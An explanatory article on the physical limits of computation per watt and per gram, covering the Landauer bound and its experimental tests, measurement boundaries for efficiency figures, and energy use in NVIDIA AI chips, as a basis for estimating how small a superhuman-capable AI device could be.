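# Physical limits on computation per watt and per gram, and how small a superhuman AI device could be

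## What is measured: operations, energy, precision and kinds of limit

Physics sets lower bounds on the energy, matter and time a computer needs. Some of these bounds come from thermodynamics, which fixes the least heat a machine must release when it discards information. Others come from the materials and designs that engineers use. The most capable AI systems run on data-centre hardware, whereas the human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) puts the brain's efficiency orders of magnitude above that of AI systems. How small and low-powered a machine running a superhuman AI could be depends largely on how much of that gap engineers can close, and on whether physical limits prevent them from closing it. Working this out takes only a few units, and some care about what published efficiency figures include.

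### Joules, operations and networks

The joule is the standard unit of energy, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. The watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day. Takahashi and Hayashi state that the energy a system consumes equals the heat it releases, plus any work it does on the outside world, plus any energy it stores. A processor does no work on its surroundings and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the power it draws becomes heat that has to be removed.

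A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. An operation is one multiplication or one addition of two numbers. Most of the arithmetic on AI chips consists of multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Each counts as two operations, but some engineers count it as one, which can change an efficiency figure by a factor of two.

The measure of energy efficiency is operations per joule. Manufacturers and supercomputer rankings usually quote operations per second per watt instead, the form that *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) calls a fundamental metric. The two are the same number. The German supercomputer JUPITER Booster gives a worked example: according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), it performs 1.0 × 10^18 operations per second, on 64-bit numbers, while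 drawing 15.79 megawatts. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so

1.0 × 10^18 operations per second ÷ 15.79 × 10^6 joules per second ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 operations per joule.

The seconds cancel. Turned upside down, the figure says that each operation costs about 1.6 × 10^-11 joules.

A neural network is a very long sequence of such operations. Its weights are stored numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves. Running the trained network is called inference. A language model does this one token at a time, and a token is a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. A network with 100 billion weights that uses each one once per token performs 100 billion multiply-accumulates, or 200 billion operations, per token. Generating ten tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, would require 2 trillion operations per second and about 32 watts at JUPITER's efficiency.

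Thirty-two watts is less than many laptop chargers supply, but there is some reason to doubt the result. It uses an efficiency that engineers measured on a different task and at a different numerical precision, and it assumes that the memory can deliver the weights as fast as the processor can multiply them.

### Precision

Precision is the number of bits a machine uses to store and compute with each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Weather models and physics simulations usually need 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, and much of their inference now runs at 8 bits or fewer.

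Lower precision can greatly increase a machine's headline speed. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists three speeds for Lux, a machine with more than 4,000 AMD accelerator chips: a peak of 317 petaflops (3.17 × 10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits, 20 exaflops (2 × 10^19) at 8 bits, and 40 exaflops at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is about 126 times the 64-bit figure on the same hardware. If Lux drew equal power in each mode, its operations per joule would differ by the same factor.

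Precision matters mostly because of the multiplying circuit. Each bit of one number is multiplied by each bit of the other, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the precision. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up chips, and that a 16-bit one would need about 4,800 if the square rule held exactly. They acknowledge that the rule is naive, and real machines depart from it. Lux only doubles its speed between 8 and 4 bits, where the rule would predict a fourfold gain. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine, which uses general-purpose processors without accelerators, speeds up only 3.6-fold when it moves from 64-bit to mixed-precision work, Tom's Hardware reports. No fixed ratio therefore converts a 64-bit figure into a 4-bit one. Each figure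 needs its precision stated, and two figures at different precisions can't be compared until someone has worked out how each machine performs at the other's precision.

Low precision can also make a network less accurate, which operations per joule does not measure, so a chip that does more operations per joule is not necessarily better. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026), a paper on very low-power devices, notes that makers of in-memory chips, which compute inside the memory itself, often report efficiency at 8 bits or below, and that this efficiency may come with lower accuracy, depending on the application.

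### The measurement boundary

Every efficiency figure divides the work done by the energy used within a chosen measurement boundary. That boundary may enclose only the arithmetic core, the whole chip, the board with its memory, or the complete system with its power supply, network and cooling. Widening the boundary lowers the efficiency, often by a large factor.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of language models on personal computers and other local hardware, measured joules per query by sampling the power draw at short intervals and adding up the samples over time. The published figure of 480 watts for one of the machines, an Apple Mac Studio, is what the power supply can deliver continuously to the whole computer, and the chip draws far less even under sustained AI work. The study instead counted the power of the graphics processor alone, because that was also what the instruments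 on the rival platforms reported. If the graphics processor drew 60 watts, for example, dividing the same work by 480 watts would have made the Mac look one-eighth as efficient as it was.

Even with written measurement rules, a single supercomputer ranking can mix figures that count different parts of a machine. The Green500 ranks the machines on the TOP500, the standard list of supercomputers, by operations per joule on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. The measurement rules come from *HPC System Power & Energy Measurement Methodology for Benchmarking*, by EE HPC WG, a group devoted to energy-efficient supercomputing. They cover how often and for how long to sample, how much of the machine to meter, which subsystems to include, and where the meter sits and how accurate it is. They allow three levels of rigour, which Bates, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe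 in slides for a Green500 meeting. At level 1, a submitter may meter as little as a tenth of a large machine and has to count only the computing parts and the network. At level 3, the submitter has to measure the whole machine and every subsystem that takes part. On the June 2021 list, 139 machines had level 1 figures and 14 had level 3, while for 318 the power was derived rather than measured.

The share of peak performance a machine reaches also depends on the task. On Linpack, which suits such machines well, Lux delivered 220.79 of its 317 peak petaflops, or about 70 percent. Language models usually reach a smaller share. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the misleading nature of peak figures for these models to arithmetic units that sit idle much of the time waiting for memory, and to data movement that takes more energy than the multiply-accumulates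 on the specification sheet. It also lists an IBM chip, NorthPole, with up to five times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre processor. That comparison used image recognition, so it is weak evidence of how NorthPole would perform on a large language model.

Takahashi and Hayashi give a short proof of an extreme case of the boundary problem. If a machine starts with a supply of memory already set to zeros, and the energy used to zero it isn't counted, the machine can copy data into that memory by reversible steps and, in principle, release as little heat as one likes. Its bits per joule then have no upper limit. This is consistent with physics because the uncounted energy was spent preparing the memory. A thermodynamic limit returns once the account includes resetting the memory for its next use.

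### Laws, ceilings and records

Arguments about how efficient computers could become often run together three different things, all of which people call limits.

A law of nature applies to any machine, whatever its material or design. The standard example is the Landauer bound, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or some 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. No invention will lower the bound at that temperature, but it applies only to erasure.

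A ceiling on operations per joule applies to one class of machine and may not hold for another. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips, meaning digital silicon chips that turn their switching energy into heat at every step, could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits. They chose 4 bits to get an optimistic upper bound, and they left out reversible devices, which avoid that energy loss. Such estimates are uncertain. For transistor switching alone, their range runs from 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18, a factor of more than 3,000. Ho and colleagues also mention an earlier prediction that 2005 technology would reach at most around 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Machines built on later technology have far exceeded that, which does not show that the prediction was wrong for 2005 technology.

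A record is the best result so far, so it sets a lower bound on the efficiency that is possible but doesn't show how much improvement remains. TOP500 (2026) ranks the French machine KAIROS first on the June 2026 Green500, with 7.3 × 10^10 operations per joule at 64 bits. KAIROS was still first in November, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Records also depend on small differences between machines. The runner-up, ROMEO-2025, has the same architecture but reaches 7.1 × 10^10, a shortfall that TOP500 attributes to its larger size.

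The three numbers are not directly comparable. The ceiling is for 4-bit operations, while the record is for 64-bit operations and covers more than a processor, so the ratio between them, about 64,000, does not measure how far conventional chips could improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that their ceiling is roughly two hundred times the efficiency of 2023 microprocessors. The Landauer figure is even less comparable because it counts erased bits, and converting it to operations requires knowing how many bits each operation erases.

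### The device, its watts and its grams

A superhuman-capable device is a self-contained machine that can run an AI system that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual work. Self-contained means that the device stores the system's weights and does its own inference, so a phone that passes every question to a data centre does not qualify. "Most intellectual work" excludes narrow systems such as chess programs, which have run on ordinary phones for years at a level no grandmaster can beat. Nobody knows how many operations per second a superhuman system would need, and this is one of the larger uncertainties in estimating how small the device could be.

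The size of the device depends on the computation needed to run the system, which is far less than the computation needed to train it. In training, each token passes forward through the network much as it does in inference, and then a backward pass through the same layers is used to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training the example network of 100 billion weights takes around 600 billion operations per token. Training it on ten trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, as many as the finished network would use to write 30 trillion tokens, which would take some 95,000 years at ten tokens a second. But a developer needs to train the network only once, in a building of any size, and can then copy the weights into any number of devices.

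A small device needs high computation per gram, measured in operations per second for each gram of machine, as well as high computation per watt. Doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on the other. Power use adds mass because the device has to carry its power supply. A lithium-ion battery stores very roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the 32-watt network above would need about 3 kilograms of battery to run for a day. If the arithmetic were ten times as efficient, the battery would weigh about 300 grams, but the memory chips would weigh the same as before. They would still have to hold 100 billion weights, which fill 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each or 50 gigabytes at 4 bits.

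Improving one measure can also worsen the other. Many circuits use less energy per operation when they run slowly, but the device then needs more of them to maintain the same overall speed, which adds mass. Packing the circuits tightly means the same heat has to leave through a smaller surface, and the metal or coolant that removes it also adds mass.

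## The Landauer bound: the least heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, which argued that a computing step must release a minimum amount of heat only if it is logically irreversible, meaning that its outputs don't determine its inputs. John von Neumann had earlier conjectured that every elementary step must release some heat. An AND gate is irreversible because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. Resetting a memory to zero is the simplest case, because afterwards the memory holds a 0 whatever it held before.

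### Deriving the bound

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the bound from a memory with two states. The memory can be pictured as a particle in a landscape with two equal wells and a hill between them. The particle represents 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. The surrounding air or water, at temperature T, constantly jostles the particle, but the hill is high enough that the jostling rarely carries it across.

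A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

1. Before the reset, the memory is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. That is two states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset, the particle is certainly in the left well. That is one state, and k ln 1 is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The memory has lost k ln 2, so the surroundings must have gained at least that much.
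4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Q must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin,

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules,

which is where the earlier figure of 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule comes from. The quantity kT, about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at this temperature, is a convenient unit for such small energies, and the bound is 0.69 kT. The energy comes from whoever performs the reset. The memory stores as much energy at the end as it did at the start, so all the work that went in comes out as heat.

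The minimum of 0.69 kT assumes that the reset always works, that 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that the two wells have the same shape. It changes if any of these assumptions is false. Bérut and colleagues give the formula for an unreliable reset. If the particle ends in the correct well only 80 percent of the time, the minimum drops to 0.19 kT, because much of the uncertainty remains. The minimum is also lower when one value is more likely than the other. A bit that is 1 only a tenth of the time carries 0.47 bits of entropy, so a reset designed for those odds could in principle release as little as 0.47 times the 0.69 kT minimum.

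Unequal wells can also reduce the work needed for erasure. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, reports an experiment in which erasing a bit held in an asymmetric pair of wells took less than kT ln 2 of work. A particle has more room, and therefore more entropy, in a wide well than in a narrow one, so a reset into the wide well lowers entropy by less than a reset between equal wells. The saving disappears when the memory stores new data, because half the time the particle has to go back into the narrow well, and squeezing it in takes, on average, exactly as much work as the reset saved.

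The second law requires that erasing a bit increase entropy elsewhere, usually by releasing heat. Vaccaro and Barnett (2011) argue in *Information Erasure Without an Energy Cost* that a machine could do this with another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, but electronic hardware does it with heat.

### Measuring the heat from one bit

The bound went untested for half a century because nobody could measure so little heat. Bérut and colleagues did it in 2012 with a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped ten thousand times a second between two points about a micrometre apart. Focused light attracts the bead, so the two points acted as wells, one representing 0 and the other 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the energy barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the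 flow dragged the bead towards the 0 well, stopped the flow and turned the laser back up. The procedure was the same whichever well the bead started in. They ran it a few hundred times at each setting and calculated the heat from camera records of the bead's path.

The average heat fell as the push became longer and gentler. Fitting a curve to the results and extending it to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, compared with the bound of 0.69 kT. The individual points had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. Some single runs released less heat than the bound, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules supplied part of the push. This does not violate the bound, which applies only to the average.

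The experiment had weaknesses. At most about 95 percent of the resets succeeded, because the bead could escape while the hill was still rising, and the fitted figure covers only the runs that ended in the correct well. The researchers also counted only the heat from the dragging and used a simulation to estimate the rest at about a tenth of the bound.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer had better control in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014). A feedback trap creates virtual wells by tracking a particle and applying, at each moment, the force it would feel in a chosen landscape, so the experimenters can give the hill and wells any shape. Their results also agreed with the bound. In a control experiment, they manipulated the particle in a similar way without merging the two states and found that they could do this reversibly, so the heat is unlikely to have come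 from the handling of the particle.

Other groups tested devices closer to real memory. In 2016 Hong and colleagues stored a bit in the direction of a nanomagnet's magnetisation, flipped it with an external field and measured the energy lost with a laser probe. The loss was about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly 45 percent above the bound. According to *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016), this result is compatible with the limit.

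*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which stored a bit in the position of a cantilever, a tiny springboard that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. A fast feedback loop adjusts the voltage on a nearby electrode so that the tip moves as if it sat in a pair of energy wells. The group had already matched the bound to within 1 percent on this kind of device by resetting the bit slowly.

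Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, measured the heat from erasing a bit in a silicon DRAM cell, the transistor and capacitor that hold one bit of a computer's working memory. Their cell let them count single electrons. Over 1,998 cycles, the heat stayed above the bound even when they gave each step as much time as it needed to settle, and the excess grew as they made the erasure more reliable.

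Shimizu and colleagues traced the excess heat to the shape of the energy landscape. A DRAM cell has a single energy well, unlike the bead, which had two, and it keeps its charge only because a transistor slows the leak. The stored charge is therefore out of equilibrium with the wire that feeds the cell, and when it relaxes, its energy turns to heat, however long that takes. For the erasure they describe in detail, their formula gives about 4.3 kT, roughly six times the bound. They expect the same constraint across modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one type of cell.

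### The cost of erasing quickly

The heat reaches kT ln 2 only if the erasure is infinitely slow. For a particle that moves against heavy friction, as the bead does in water, the least average work for an erasure that lasts a time τ is

kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

provided that the memory has settled by the end. The extra term comes from friction. Dragging the bead twice as fast takes twice the force over the same distance, and so produces twice the heat. B is roughly the time the particle would need to drift from one well to the other by itself.

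For the bead, B was about 8 seconds, so getting within 10 percent of the bound would take about two minutes. For the cantilever, Barros and colleagues fitted a B of 4.2 vibration periods, or about 4 milliseconds, which cuts the time to about 56 milliseconds. A chip that runs at a billion cycles a second has one nanosecond per cycle, so its memory would need a B of about 0.07 nanoseconds to stay within 10 percent of the bound. The formula doesn't rule this out, since a smaller bit has less distance to cover, but none of these experiments came near it.

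The formula also fails for very fast erasures in a system with little friction. The cantilever takes about 2 milliseconds to exchange heat with the air. In a shorter erasure, the heat has no time to leave, and the reset resembles the sudden compression of a gas to half its volume. The memory's temperature doubles, and in this idealised case the reset takes about kT of work, compared with 0.69 kT for a slow reset. Moving the tip quickly takes additional work.

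Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find better ways of moving the wells. For an erasure lasting one vibration period, the network's procedure took a quarter of the work of the simple one. Across fast erasures generally, the network's procedures failed 0.1 to 1 percent of the time, while the simple procedure became useless. The work still rose as the erasures got shorter, but more slowly than the formula for slow erasures predicts. The researchers do not claim that these procedures are the best possible, so the minimum work could be lower.

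### The barrier and the heat

The energy barrier that keeps a bit from flipping by accident is different from the heat that the memory must release when the bit is erased, though discussions of these limits often merge the two. The barrier has to be many times kT in any reliable memory, whereas the heat can be as low as 0.69 kT.

The bead crossed a hill of 2.2 kT by chance about every 10 seconds, and a hill of just over 8 kT about every 3,000 seconds. Each extra kT multiplies the waiting time by about 2.7, so keeping this bead in place for ten years would take a hill of around 20 kT. A memory with billions of bits needs a higher hill, because a failure in any one bit counts.

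An erasure can release less than 20 kT of heat because the experimenters lower the hill before they push the bead and raise it again afterwards. If they do this slowly, they recover the energy exchanged in lowering the hill when they raise it. The cantilever's hill was 12.5 kT high, and a slow erasure released about 0.7 kT.

In the DRAM cell, the charge that makes the bit reliable also carries the energy that turns to heat, so doubling the charge quadruples the loss. Conventional chips likewise lose energy at every switch to keep their bits reliable. This loss is a consequence of how their circuits work, and circuits that recover their energy are an attempt to avoid it.

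The bead experiment did not save any energy overall either. The laser beam carried 15 milliwatts during the push, so in ten seconds it delivered 0.15 joules, about 5 × 10^19 times the bound. The published figure includes only the heat from the bead. That is the right quantity for testing a law about memories, but it is very little evidence of how efficient a complete machine would be.

### Why a refrigerator doesn't help

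The bound is proportional to temperature. At 30 kelvin it is a tenth of its room-temperature value, and in 2018 Gaudenzi and colleagues reported erasing bits in molecular magnets at 1 kelvin with the minimum energy the bound allows at that temperature. Cooling a computer therefore lowers the minimum heat from each erasure, not counting the energy needed to keep it cold.

On Earth, cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, because the heat has to be moved to warmer surroundings. *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) gives a short proof. If a computer at a low temperature T* releases heat E, and a refrigerator moves that heat to a room at temperature T, the cold side loses entropy E/T*. The room receives E plus the refrigerator's work W, so it gains entropy (E + W)/T. The gain must be at least as large as the loss,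 so E + W is at least E × T/T*.

Cooling a device from 300 to 30 kelvin cuts the minimum heat from erasing a bit to a tenth, but even a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to remove each joule of that heat and release it at 300 kelvin. The total energy is then the same as without cooling, and real refrigerators use more. Cooling can still help for other reasons, such as lower losses in the wiring. A machine in deep space could radiate its heat into a sky at about 3 kelvin, where the bound is a hundred times lower, but a device carried around on Earth has to release its heat at around 300 kelvin.

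### Is the argument circular?

Some philosophers of physics doubt that the derivation proves anything. The dispute grew out of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a door so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. The demon would create a temperature difference without doing any work, which would break the second law. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, argued that the demon has to record what it sees and eventually erase the record, and that the heat from the erasure offsets whatever the sorting gained.

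John Earman and John Norton objected in *Exorcist XIV*, a two-part paper whose first part appeared in 1998. If the demon is subject to the second law, that alone explains why it can't break the law, and talk of information adds nothing to the explanation. If it isn't, Landauer's principle can't be derived from the second law and needs an independent justification. The derivation above is open to this objection because its third step assumes the second law.

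Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, accepted much of this. He agreed that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but argued that it is still useful because it shows where in a computation the unavoidable heat arises. His concession doesn't weaken the bound as a limit on devices, since a bound that follows from the second law is as secure as the law itself.

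Norton's later objection, in *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), is more fundamental because it challenges the first step of the derivation. The particle in a real memory cell is in one well or the other and cannot move freely between them. Norton argued that random contents therefore do not justify assigning the cell an extra k ln 2 of entropy. If he is right, the reset removes no entropy from the memory, and the derivation gives no reason for the surroundings to gain any.

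Frank (2018), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, offers a proof that addresses part of this problem by considering which bits must raise total entropy when erased. Frank concedes that if a bit is random and uncorrelated with anything else, a machine can move its entropy into the surroundings and later draw the same amount back, so total entropy need not rise. Erasing such a bit releases heat, but the process is reversible.

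The bits in a computer are rarely like that, because the machine has computed nearly all of them from other bits. A random bit A and its copy B together have only one bit of entropy, since anyone who knows A knows B. Suppose the machine erases B without using A. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the information in B passes into the motion of the surrounding atoms. Those motions soon become too scrambled for anyone to trace their connection with A. A still has one bit of entropy, and the surroundings have gained another. This increase of k ln 2 is permanent, and at temperature T it corresponds to kT ln 2 of heat.

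Frank thinks this settles the matter, and he calls the experiments redundant as proof. But his argument treats entropy as a measure of what an observer could know, which is close to the idea Norton rejects, so it probably wouldn't convince Norton. The argument also explains why a machine could avoid the heat by using A to undo B instead of erasing B, which is the idea behind reversible logic.

### Erasures per operation

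Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, which erases eight bits, and they add a little for intermediate results and round to ten. At about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put current hardware at about 10^13, some three million times lower, but don't state the precision of those operations or which hardware's power the figure includes. The earlier example of a network with 100 billion weights, writing ten tokens a second, would need about 70 nanowatts at the limit and 0.2 watts at their figure for current hardware.

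Davidson and colleagues call ten a rough ballpark estimate, and it could be too low. A standard 8-bit multiplier uses 64 AND gates to form the bit-by-bit products before it adds any of them. If the circuit erased each intermediate bit separately, the count would run into the hundreds. Frank points out that a circuit could in principle move from its old state to its new one in a single slow step, without a separate erasure at each gate. That would keep the count near ten, but today's multipliers don't work that way.

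The estimate of bits erased could also be too high. A machine that has added a product to a running total can subtract it again if it still holds the two factors, so the addition itself erases nothing. Information is lost only when the machine rounds the total or discards the factors. The figure of 3 × 10^19 is therefore an estimated ceiling for machines that discard about as many bits as a number contains. Even if the bit count is off by a factor of ten, current hardware is at least a hundred thousand times below the ceiling.

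Tkachenko gets nearly the same result from 16-bit arithmetic. He takes the Landauer minimum to be about 5 × 10^-20 joules per operation, equivalent to 17 erasures, or roughly one for each bit of the number. This allows 2 × 10^19 operations per joule. For a recent Nvidia processor he gives 5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, ten million times more.

He also compares the energy used by a whole language model with its digital Landauer minimum. Llama 65B, which has 65 billion weights, takes about 4 joules per token on the hardware he considers, and he puts the minimum at 5 × 10^-8 joules. Two operations per weight at his energy per operation would give 6.5 × 10^-9 joules, about eight times less, so his minimum is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

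His main argument is that a neural network doesn't have to release even this much heat. In analog computing, which uses continuous quantities such as currents or light in place of bits, a signal can pass through a material that multiplies it by the weights, and thermodynamics sets no minimum loss for that step. Resetting the neurons, the units that add up the weighted signals and switch on above a threshold, still releases heat. The 65 billion weights stay where they are, and only the neurons' on-or-off states need erasing, so the minimum falls to about 10^-14 joules per token, or a few million times kT.

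In a second design, the whole network is one physical system that slides gradually into a new resting position as its input changes. Because it has no separate stable states to reset, Tkachenko's minimum heat for inference is zero, provided the input changes slowly compared with the time the system takes to settle. As with the bead, running it faster produces more heat.

Both analog results are bounds for idealised hardware, and Tkachenko did not build either machine. He attributes the excess over the Landauer minimum in the digital chips that now run these models to error correction, clocking and other overheads. He sees no clear way to close most of the gap.

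## Where the energy goes in today's AI chips

A conventional chip represents a bit as a voltage on a small piece of conductor, and changes the bit by charging or discharging the conductor. Nearly all the energy an AI chip uses goes into moving this charge. Most of it probably goes into charging wires, and a smaller part into the transistors that do the arithmetic.

### Charging and draining

A conductor's capacitance, C, is the amount of charge it takes up per volt. To turn a 0 into a 1, the chip connects the conductor to a power supply at voltage V. The supply delivers a charge CV at that voltage, which takes CV² of energy. Half of this is stored on the conductor, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor carrying the current. When the bit goes back to 0, the chip drains the conductor to ground and the stored half becomes heat as well. Each transition turns ½CV² of energy into heat.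 A transistor with less resistance moves the charge faster but produces just as much heat, because the loss comes from applying the full voltage at once.

Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. Halving the voltage would cut the energy per transition to a quarter, but the transistors would switch more slowly and leak current for longer during each operation.

The wires on a chip have capacitance too. Ho and colleagues put it at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and found that it barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Shrinking a transistor reduces its capacitance, but making a wire thinner barely changes its capacitance per centimetre, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of a processor's switching energy to wires, and they think the share has since grown.

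NVIDIA's H100 chip, launched in 2022, has an area of 814 square millimetres, so it is about 2.9 centimetres across. A wire that long has a capacitance of 5.7 picofarads, and flipping it at 0.7 volts takes 1.4 picojoules. (A picojoule is 10^-12 joules, about 350 million times the Landauer bound.) Successive bits of random data differ half the time, so sending a bit takes about 0.7 picojoules on average.

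Transistors also leak a little current when off. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamps, a figure reported for an older flat design, the chip would lose 520 of its rated 700 watts without computing anything. Manufacturers largely avoided the leakage-dominated chips that an industry roadmap predicted in the early 2000s by adopting the FinFET, whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current more completely. At a leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for FinFETs of roughly the 10-nanometre generation, the same transistors would together lose about a hundredth of a watt. A real chip falls in between, since faster transistors generally leak more.

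These figures help explain why the H100 uses so much more energy than the Landauer bound. The chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so at 700 watts it uses 3.8 × 10^-7 joules per cycle. If a tenth of its transistors switch each cycle, which Ho and colleagues consider typical, each switch uses about 4.8 × 10^-17 joules, some 16,000 times the bound. This average attributes all of the chip's energy use to transistor switching, including the energy used to drive wires. The H100 performs about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so each operation takes about 15,000 switches and uses roughly 240 million times the Landauer bound.

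The number of switches is high because most of the transistors are not in multipliers. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, whereas a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Many of the others store or route data or handle other number formats. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit work, which is still about ten times as many as the multipliers need.

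### The cost of moving a bit

In 2023, Ho and colleagues compiled typical values for energy use, which they warn vary with the hardware and the task. The right-hand column lists their per-bit values multiplied by sixteen.

| Step | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Energy per 16-bit number (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation, arithmetic circuit only | | 0.15 |
| Moving data across a chip | 0.6 | 9.6 |
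| Moving data to another chip | 1–10 | 16–160 |
| Reading data from main memory (DRAM) | about 5 | about 80 |

Moving data across a chip takes close to the 0.7 picojoules calculated above from the wire's capacitance. Reading a number from memory takes over 500 times as much energy as multiplying it, because the signal has to charge long wires inside the memory chips and then more wires on the way to the processor.

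At peak speed, the whole H100 chip uses 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, about five times what the arithmetic circuit needs. It would use more if every number came from memory, or even from the far side of the chip. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work, lets the chip load a block of weights once, hold it beside the arithmetic units, and reuse it many times.

Arithmetic takes much less energy per operation than it did in 2023, and memory has become faster. The H100's successors are Blackwell, from 2024, and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives memory speeds of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. NVIDIA lists 19.2 for Rubin. At 5 picojoules per bit, memory running at full speed would draw about 130 watts in the H100, 320 in the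 B200 and 770 in Rubin. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts total power at about 1,000 watts for the B200 and 1,800 to 2,300 for Rubin. Memory's share of total power would then have risen from about a fifth in the H100 to more than a third in Rubin. Newer memory probably uses less than 5 picojoules per bit, in which case the recent shares are smaller.

### Operations per joule, from the H100 to Rubin

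The table below gives each chip's peak efficiency in trillions of operations per joule, which is its maximum speed divided by its rated power. The rated power covers the processor and the memory packaged with it. All the speeds are dense, meaning that the chip performs every multiplication. Manufacturers also advertise sparse speeds, which also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
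|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | no 4-bit mode |
| Blackwell | about 2 | about 4 | about 9 |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

The ranges for Rubin reflect uncertainty about its power draw. The 8-bit figures agree with an independent comparison. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post relaying an analysis by SemiAnalysis, reports that dense 8-bit operations per joule rose 47 percent from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83 percent from Blackwell to Rubin. Working back from Rubin's lower figure of 7.6 gives 4.2 for Blackwell and 2.8 for the H100, which is twice the H100's 16-bit figure.

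At 4 bits, however, Sharma's table lists about 40 trillion operations per joule for Blackwell and 25 trillion for Rubin, which would make the newer chip less efficient. Both figures include operations skipped because an input is zero. The Blackwell figure looks wrong, because SemiAnalysis lists 9 × 10^15 dense 4-bit operations per second for Blackwell's B200, or 9 trillion per joule at 1,000 watts, and including skipped operations would only double that to 18 trillion.

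*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the energy efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. The most efficient chip at 16-bit precision was then Meta's in-house MTIA, at 2.1 trillion operations per joule. The institute's *AI energy use* page, which has entries as late as September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year.

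At that rate, efficiency would become 3.8 times as high in four years. From the H100 to Rubin, it became 1.2 to 1.6 times as high at 16 bits and 2.7 to 3.4 times as high at 8 bits. Rubin at 4 bits is more than five times as efficient as the H100 at 8 bits. One company's chips are a small sample, and Epoch AI's trend also covers other makers. But NVIDIA's recent gains have come largely from using fewer bits, which needs smaller multipliers and moves less data, so developers who need 16-bit accuracy have gained much less.

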